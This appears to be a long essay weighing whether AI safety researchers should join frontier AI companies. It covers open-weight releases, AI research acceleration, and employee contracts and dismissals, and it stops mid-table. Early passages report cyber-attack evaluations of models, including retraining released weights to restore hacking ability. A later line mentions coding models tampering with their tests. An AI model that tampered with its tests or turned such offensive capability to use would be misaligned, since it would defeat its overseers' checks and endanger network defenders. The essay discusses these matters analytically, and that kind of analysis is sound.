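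The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Because Moonshot published the weights, an attacker could also retrain the released model on security material and might get some of the lost ability back.

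The benefit of the cuts depends on what attackers could already download. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open score on this test by about five points, but with them it didn't raise the score at all. This is a real benefit, and Moonshot got it by giving up some of its model's ability.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the benefit look smaller. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the trimmed model as the first with open weights to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, at attacking simulated company networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither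 could break into the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every run they completed. The simulated networks had no staff or software actively defending them, so real ones could be harder to attack.

K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks. Training it to refuse them would have been an obvious next project for a safety team. This would not have stopped a skilled attacker with the weights, but it might have stopped people who use the model through Moonshot's own service and can't retrain it.

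The timing could also have been better. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's online service, which was available 12 days before the deadline for the weights. But AISI published its results on December 8, about five weeks after that deadline and too late to affect the decision to release the weights. A safety hire would not have needed to convince Moonshot that the model was dangerous, only that it should wait for such a test. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that a company can learn from limited access while it can still withhold the weights.

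Moonshot justified publishing K3.1 Pro by arguing that it would not advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Maier reports the company's claim that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument about defenders is good, but the comparison with closed models is a weak basis for a safety rule. As closed models improve, Moonshot can publish increasingly dangerous models without breaking the rule. A fixed limit on hacking ability would eventually require the company to stop.

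### Who publishes weights

Companies that publish weights range from startups to some of the largest technology groups. Casper and colleagues examined what the developers of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 reported about safeguards suited to open weights. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, mostly in a paragraph or less. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered model. None reported training its model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

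| Developer | Open model | Reported choosing data for safety | Reported testing an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | A paragraph | Yes, in a separate paper |
| Google | Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | A paragraph | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-Nano | A paragraph | No |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | A whole section | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No |
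| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No | No |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 | No | No |

These companies may have done more than they reported, and all of this evidence dates from October 2025. Moonshot's comparison a year later was more informative than most of these reports, so practice among Chinese developers may be improving.

Meta became known for open AI through its Llama models, but its current safety framework makes it hard to justify publishing the weights of its best models. Publishing the weights of a high-risk model such as Muse Spark 1.1 would make Meta's promise to protect them from theft pointless, and would let anyone remove the safeguards that reduced the risk. A safety researcher at Meta could therefore use the company's own framework to argue against publishing them. Anthropic has kept the weights of its Claude models closed, so its staff don't face the question of whether to publish a high-risk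 model's weights.

The strongest open models now come from China. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

It is harder to say who does the safety work on these models. Olson's count of safety staff included none of the Chinese developers. The best-documented example of people doing this work at a company that releases weights is OpenAI's group of advisers and the staff who tested gpt-oss. Someone at Moonshot traced the hacking ability of the company's model to its sources and measured the effect of removing them, but those results don't show whether Moonshot has a separate safety team or whether such a team could have stopped the release.

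### Whether one more careful person helps

The case for joining a company that releases model weights is strongest if the new hire might prevent a release. A published model stays available permanently, whereas a company that keeps its weights private may be able to correct a mistake within a few weeks. The hire would also have few competitors for the work, since Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models.

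But another company may soon publish something just as dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would create a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, that a competitor would publish an equally dangerous one four months later, and that the hire has a 5% chance of persuading her employer not to publish. She would then directly reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 170 in a million. If nobody else would publish such a model for three years, the reduction would be nine times as large. She therefore does most good at an open-weight company that is clearly ahead of the others. Even a four-month delay could matter if defenders used it to repair the software that attackers would target.

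A safety researcher who can't prevent a release can still make the published model less dangerous wherever it is used. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to a Kimi model, and that the AI startup Thinking Machines used another Kimi model to produce early training data for its own model. Any dangerous knowledge the researcher kept out of the weights would be missing from every copy. But the copies would also spread any dangerous abilities she hadn't thought to remove, along with the model's general strength, which also affects how fast competitors move.

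Openness also has safety benefits to weigh against these dangers. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because their developers had published the weights, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. These benefits are reasons to worry less about a company that publishes weights, but weaker reasons to work there, because she could do the same research at a university. As an employee, she could make the model more useful to outsiders. Some major developers have terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith safety testing. If her employer does, she could try to persuade it to remove them, which would burden the company very little.

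She may not need to join to improve the safeguards either. *Deep Ignorance* came from researchers at a nonprofit, a government institute and a university, who published their code and models for any developer to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. But nobody outside the company can filter its next training run. Someone inside has to persuade it to use the method and check that the filter works on a much larger model, and at most of these companies it isn't publicly known whether anyone has that job.

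## How much each company adds to the race

Much safety work improves a company's product, which brings in money to train the next model. Some doesn't help sell the product, such as removing biology papers from a model's training data. A safety hire can also strengthen her employer just by improving its reputation. How much this should worry her depends on what the company does with these advantages.

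### Safety work that makes models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that sped up the field. Critics of company safety work think other research could do the same. Oversight research often relies on AI that can check an expert's work, and such an AI can probably do some of that work too. A test for a dangerous ability gives engineers a score to raise. Interpretability may reveal how to build a more efficient model. One of these critics argues that a company will use its researchers' findings to advance capabilities whenever it can. Carlsmith is less worried. He sees arguments on both sides, but thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious in the past about safety research that might advance capabilities.

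The harm a safety hire does by speeding up her company depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company of 4,500 people, about the size of OpenAI, has brought transformative AI six months closer, or about an hour per employee. Suppose also that each extra month before transformative AI arrives would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A safety hire who speeds the company up as much as its average employee does then adds about 1.3 in a million to the risk. In the earlier example, her work directly cut the risk by 15 in a million, so her job still does far more good than harm. But if an extra month lowered the risk by a full percentage point, she would add about 13 in a million, which would cancel nearly all the benefit.

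Most safety staff probably speed their company up less than its average employee does, but a few could speed it up far more. With the first set of numbers, a safety technique that brought transformative AI one week closer would add 230 in a million to the risk, enough to cancel out the work of 15 safety hires. A researcher can reduce this danger by choosing work with little commercial use, such as reviewing the logs of internal AI agents.

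The same discovery matters more at some companies than at others. An improvement at Anthropic or OpenAI advances the best public models, while at Meta, whose models are well behind, it would mostly help the company catch up. This difference disappears if the researcher publishes the discovery, because then everyone can use it.

### How far companies steer safety staff towards the product

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly called the company heavily biased towards safety work that also makes models more capable. His remark carries some weight because he works there, although a critic of the companies reported it. That critic and the researcher who replied disagreed about how bad the problem is, but both suspected it is worst at OpenAI.

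These are impressions, and a company's split of computing power between safety and capabilities would be better evidence. METR planned to check this split at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic therefore missed a chance to back up its reputation with a figure, and outsiders know no more about its split than about OpenAI's.

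Some evidence in Anthropic's favour comes from a former employee with little reason to flatter it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes leaving partly because Zarkesh doubted that the company's existence had made the world better. Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with recently moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety and delaying its next big pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training a model.

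Much of the visible safety work at Meta and xAI, such as Meta's defences against jailbreaks and the abuse detection xAI was hiring for, protects the product. Someone who takes such a job can expect to spend a lot of her time on problems customers or lawyers have complained about.

### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for safety may help a company recruit people, raise money and win the trust of officials, and each respected safety researcher who joins adds a little to it. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of the company than he felt, which is partly why he published his disagreements with it.

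This effect is probably strongest at Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety and is growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. With more revenue, the company can buy more computing power and train stronger models. It isn't clear how much of this growth comes from Anthropic's reputation, since many customers may just prefer its models. But a safety hire who does help its sales or recruitment is helping the fastest-growing company.

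That would be good if Anthropic's success makes AI safer.

### The case for a strong Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, but pointed out that he isn't neutral. He works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

Karnofsky thinks a company can reduce risk in some ways that work much better if it is competing at the frontier. It can develop safeguards that are cheap and practical enough for competitors to copy. If a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit, its competitors are under pressure to become more responsible too. It can also publish information about how its models behave in tests and in real use, which is valuable whatever its competitors do.

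He compares the first of these to campaigns for farm animals. Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, funded campaigners who asked food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He thinks companies have kept perhaps half of the promises or more, and he considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He doesn't claim AI will go the same way, and he says the risk can't become low without government policy. But he thinks it would be a shame to ignore cheap improvements while waiting for a law.

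Carlsmith makes a similar case. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things such as doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing it with everyone, demonstrating alarming behaviour in models, and supporting the right kinds of regulation and pauses. It can also try out tests for danger that might later become standard in the industry. Even a critic who advises people to refuse all jobs at frontier companies credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research.

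OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, which is some evidence that companies copy one another's precautions. But they could also follow one another in dropping precautions, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. Carlsmith says he is wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing good things that would greatly harm its business. The case for Anthropic is therefore strongest for precautions that do its business little harm.

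Karnofsky disagrees with the standard objection that all the companies would like to slow down and that any company that keeps racing makes this harder for the others. He thinks too many competitors don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier.

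He then imagines that everyone who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow a little because fewer people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the overall result would be bad, since the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. So he accepts that people like him speed up AI, but argues that their influence is worth it.

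His argument was easier to accept in July 2025 than it is now. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and endorsed the open letter about slowing AI down. OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, and Elon Musk still wants to build powerful AI first. But if Anthropic's closest competitor would slow down as part of an agreement, Anthropic can't justify its own speed by saying that its competitors want to race.

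Carlsmith's main evidence is a thought experiment in which he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic and feels worse about it. He warns that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have made OpenAI or Google DeepMind more careful, while others might have founded a different company or done capability work somewhere with weaker safety policies. Nobody can check which, so a researcher shouldn't be very confident about whether Anthropic's existence has helped or hurt.

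### A good job at a harmful company

She may not need to settle that question before accepting a job. Carlsmith reasons that an employee normally strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so a job at a harmful company is harmful by default. But her particular work may do enough good to outweigh that harm.

In the invented example above, the company of 4,500 people raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points, or 6,000 in a million, by bringing transformative AI six months closer. Unless the company has large benefits elsewhere, the world would be better off without it. A safety hire there still does good by removing 15 in a million of risk while adding 1.3, unlike a salesperson, who adds 1.3 and removes none.

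Carlsmith also asks whether it is permissible to work for a harmful organisation even when the consequences are good. His intuition is that it is, at least for some of the safety researchers he knows. One reader thought his post read like a full justification for refusing the job, and complained that he had ignored the option of working against Anthropic, for example by lobbying for an international treaty that would restrain all the companies.

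Carlsmith had partly answered the reader's objection. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but he also wants people to work out how to make AI safe, since most pauses would be meant to give them time to do that. He also thinks companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. The objection still matters for anyone who would make a good lobbyist, because a job that does some good is the wrong choice if she could do much more good elsewhere.

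### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic's critics doubt that it will use its strength as Karnofsky and Carlsmith hope. In its early years, the company stressed that safety research needed frontier models but should not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Carlsmith accepts there is at least some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as the new frontier, and its releases have routinely advanced the frontier since. Carlsmith thinks the early reluctance was genuine, because Anthropic took costly steps to hold back. He says that if Anthropic did make such a promise and break it, people should trust its other safety commitments less.

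One critic's complaint about regulation bears on Karnofsky's case. When California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic argued that the state should focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what precautions they had to take, on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions were best. The critic compared this to punishing reckless driving only after a crash, but conceded that other AI companies had behaved much worse over the bill. Anthropic's reasoning isn't absurd for a young field, but a company can hardly claim credit for showing governments what good rules look like while it argues against making such rules compulsory.

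Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving around August 2026, tries to explain how well-meaning people end up racing. If they believe Anthropic is safer than its competitors, keeping it ahead looks like a way to help the world, and they can justify almost any compromise that stops it from falling behind. The company also has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusted them, the harder it would be to defend its own speed.

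In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. It has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). The most serious charge in the letter is that Anthropic's hostility towards competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

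The letter contains no measurements, and someone who has just left a company may want to believe that leaving was right. But the incentive Zarkesh describes would exist even if everyone at Anthropic were honest. A safety hire there should expect to hear that a competitor is worse, and she should ask for evidence each time. Someone at OpenAI could make the same excuse about Anthropic, and Google's safety framework already lets the company consider a competitor's weaker safeguards.

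### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent about three years doing pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

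Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Like Zarkesh, he sensed what might be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has been careless, but better evidence that the race worries people who do capability work there, especially as he left before any of his shares had vested.

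Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time key staff who were staying endorsed the warning.

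Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he then published a plan to keep building. In the same month, he called on the whole industry to slow down.

These replies suggest that staff at Anthropic can discuss the danger openly, which helps anyone who wants to raise a concern there. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a worried person should keep building it while others do. A safety researcher can't resolve that disagreement by giving Amodei more evidence that AI is dangerous. She might do more by finding ways for companies to check that their competitors have slowed down too.

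### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear right answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

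Most of the figures come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The estimate changes with how one analyses the data.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
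| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The third row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI's help, whereas METR's guess is about 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of research labour, progress rises by only 46% unless the company also doubles its computing power for research, in which case progress doubles.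 If Tadepalli is right, limiting companies' research computing would slow the race more than it would if METR's figure were correct.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, since publishing its methods would add to the race. But because of the redactions, the public has to take METR's word for the central estimate. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

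Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration from increasing over the next year. This gives safety research a new way to add to the race. A researcher who teaches a coding model not to tamper with its tests makes it safer, but also makes it a more reliable assistant for the people training its successor.

### What Anthropic said about its threshold

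Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public statements about its speed have lagged behind outside assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of that report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered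 a factor above two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended its share-sale filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

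The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so Anthropic's August statement was defensible. But the private version shows that the company gave the public a more confident answer than its evidence supported. A safety hire working on these reports could do some good by getting the doubts into the published version.

### What outsiders know about the other companies

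METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show that Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors. Anthropic could look like the fastest partly because it allowed METR to assess it. It would be wrong to hold that openness against Anthropic, or to assume that companies without published estimates haven't sped up.

Google said in its report on Gemini 4 Argon that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. If that is right, AI is speeding up research much less at Google than at Anthropic. But Anthropic's public figure in August was lower than METR's later estimate, so Google could be underestimating its speedup too.

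OpenAI has instead published figures on how well its models predict text. Zarkesh calls this a real olive branch, because companies guard such information closely and OpenAI had no guarantee that others would do the same. Publishing the figures could help companies agree on how to pace development together. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may also expect to benefit commercially from a system based on this measure. The figures show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but not how much of that progress is due to AI.

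In a review covering March to June 2026, METR, an outside organization, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The review did not include xAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as an assessment of the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, which is not the same as measuring how much faster each company's research is going.

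A researcher has to judge Meta and xAI mainly by what they release. Both have trailed the leaders on recent tests, so they are probably doing less to advance the frontier, but both have a lot of computing power and could add a lot of pressure if they caught up. If she joins any of the four companies other than Anthropic, she could ask its leaders to give METR the access that Anthropic did, and to let METR finish the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped.

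## Contracts, equity and the freedom to speak

A safety researcher who persuades her employer to give METR access still needs to know what she may tell it. OpenAI's technical contact for METR lost his job in October 2026, and he says the company objected to how he had communicated with the evaluator. Her freedom to speak determines how much of her research she can share outside the company, and whether she can take a warning to a regulator if the company's leaders ignore it.

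### How each restraint works

An employee normally accepts a confidentiality duty before her first day and remains bound by it after she leaves. It can restrict what she says about unreleased models, training methods and test results. Much of this information deserves protection, but evidence of danger is often confidential too, and she has to guess how broadly the company will interpret the duty. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, left in February 2025 after posting his personal ranking of coding models, which included the then unreleased Grok 3. He said xAI considered the post confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job.

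A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, including accurate criticism based on public facts. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves, often in return for severance pay. If she signs and later criticises the company, it can take her to court or private arbitration. Some agreements also forbid her to reveal that they exist, so outsiders may assume from her silence that she has no complaints.

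Vesting makes leaving a company expensive. A common schedule spreads a grant of shares over four years, so someone who leaves after one year keeps a quarter of them and loses the rest. Although the schedule doesn't restrict speech, an employee who thinks her company might fire her for speaking out will consider the loss of her unvested shares when deciding whether to do so.

Even vested shares may be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff sell them mainly in tender offers, which are occasional sales the company arranges with investors. If the company decides who may take part, it can leave a former employee with shares she has almost no way to sell. CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in such sales but limited some former employees to $2 million, until it equalised the limits in June 2024.

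Informal pressure can discourage researchers from speaking even without a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and Miles Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. A researcher may also keep quiet because her manager decides whether she gets promoted, or because colleagues who distrust her will stop showing her their work.

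### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an exit agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Departing employees had 60 days to sign under the termination papers, but OpenAI pressed at least some of them to sign within seven.

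Kokotajlo refused, risking equity worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox revealed the agreement on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of tender offers. He may not have noticed these provisions when he signed, but as chief executive he was still responsible for them.

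Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual, and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers.

OpenAI's claim that it had never used the clause is a weak defence, because it would never need to use the clause if the threat alone kept everybody quiet. People who had signed could not even warn their colleagues about the clause.

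In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). VentureBeat reported that they wanted companies to adopt four principles: not to ban criticism or punish it by withholding vested equity; to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts; to support open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The fourth is the most demanding, because it would require companies to tolerate leaks.

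Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the specific accusations were thin. The only one Kokotajlo made in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories might have said so little because they were still bound by agreements. That is plausible, since OpenAI had withdrawn the ban on criticism but not the confidentiality duties, but the signatories may also have had nothing worse to report.

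Later that summer, a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter with a list of questions. They wrote that the public needed to be able to trust the company's employment practices, among other things (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

### What the other companies have used

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024, though he said the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He also said that anyone who had signed could disclose the fact, and regretted that some agreements had left this unclear. Anthropic's practice was much milder than OpenAI's, but it started removing the terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal. Anthropic has since promised in its Responsible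 Scaling Policy that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. Meta called the book false and defamatory. She still testified to a Senate committee the following month. The dispute had little to do with catastrophic risk, but a safety researcher who accepts severance pay from Meta should expect the company to be willing to enforce any limits the agreement places on criticizing it.

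At Google DeepMind, the best-known restraint is on changing jobs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some UK staff had contracts barring them from joining a competitor for up to a year, while Google kept paying them. These clauses don't prevent criticism, but they stop a researcher who falls out with her managers from quickly taking her skills to a more careful competitor.

Little is publicly known about xAI's exit agreements. The available evidence is about current staff and includes De Kraker's departure and Devin Kim's claim that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

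### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on October 1, 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, though it did not name them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) mistakenly treats OpenAI's October 9 reply to a letter the researchers had published the day before about their treatment as the announcement. That reply dated the dismissals to "last week", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

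Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation and on an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three employees it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, and it denies that they were about safety concerns or speaking out.

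The three researchers describe different reasons for their firings. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work, and Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

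A further explanation came out later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

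Each account has some support. An employer can't check what its staff have shared if the messages delete themselves, and a company whose secrets could help its competitors has good reason to care. But OpenAI had given information about the break-in to both METR and Redwood, according to a September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), so staff contact with Redwood was not strange. The senator also cited reporting that OpenAI might have limited the outside audit. If it had, an employee who spoke to the auditors more freely than managers liked could have both broken a rule and served the public.

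OpenAI apparently did not fire people just for having critical opinions. On September 10, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Curi describes "largely freewheeling" speech policies as one of the perks AI companies offer top researchers. OpenAI seems to have tolerated fears and complaints but not what it saw as careless handling of information, and safety researchers need to share some information to do their jobs.

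The rules on sharing were evidently unclear. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while the investigation was going on. Even if the company is right about every violation, other staff now know that they could lose their jobs over a mistake in unfamiliar circumstances. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

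Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Their letter says two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If so, staff could raise the problem internally, but doing so didn't fix it.

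OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the document contained nothing confidential, and that the company had told him it would have kept him if he hadn't sent the board a memo about poor security. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had not responded to this account after more than a week. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

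A company with thousands of staff will sometimes fire people for real misconduct, including some who work on safety. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that a safety worker's dismissal was retaliation. That uncertainty can be enough to keep the remaining staff quiet.

### What shares do to judgement

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the race to build superintelligence, gave up his shares by leaving two months before any vested. He told Mills that employees have to stay six months before vesting begins. He still owned equity in OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its own six-month wait, so a new employee who left there over similar doubts would have lost less.

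Anthropic also matches shares that employees give to charity. According to one employee, relatively early employees get a 3-to-1 match on up to half of their equity, and later employees get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. The match makes leaving more costly for someone who wants to give money away. The table illustrates this for a hypothetical employee who has $300,000 of shares vesting each year, donates as much as the match covers, and leaves with one year of her grant still to vest. It ignores tax and what she would earn elsewhere, and assumes the company matches only vested shares.

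| Lost by leaving a year early (illustrative) | Later employee | Early employee |
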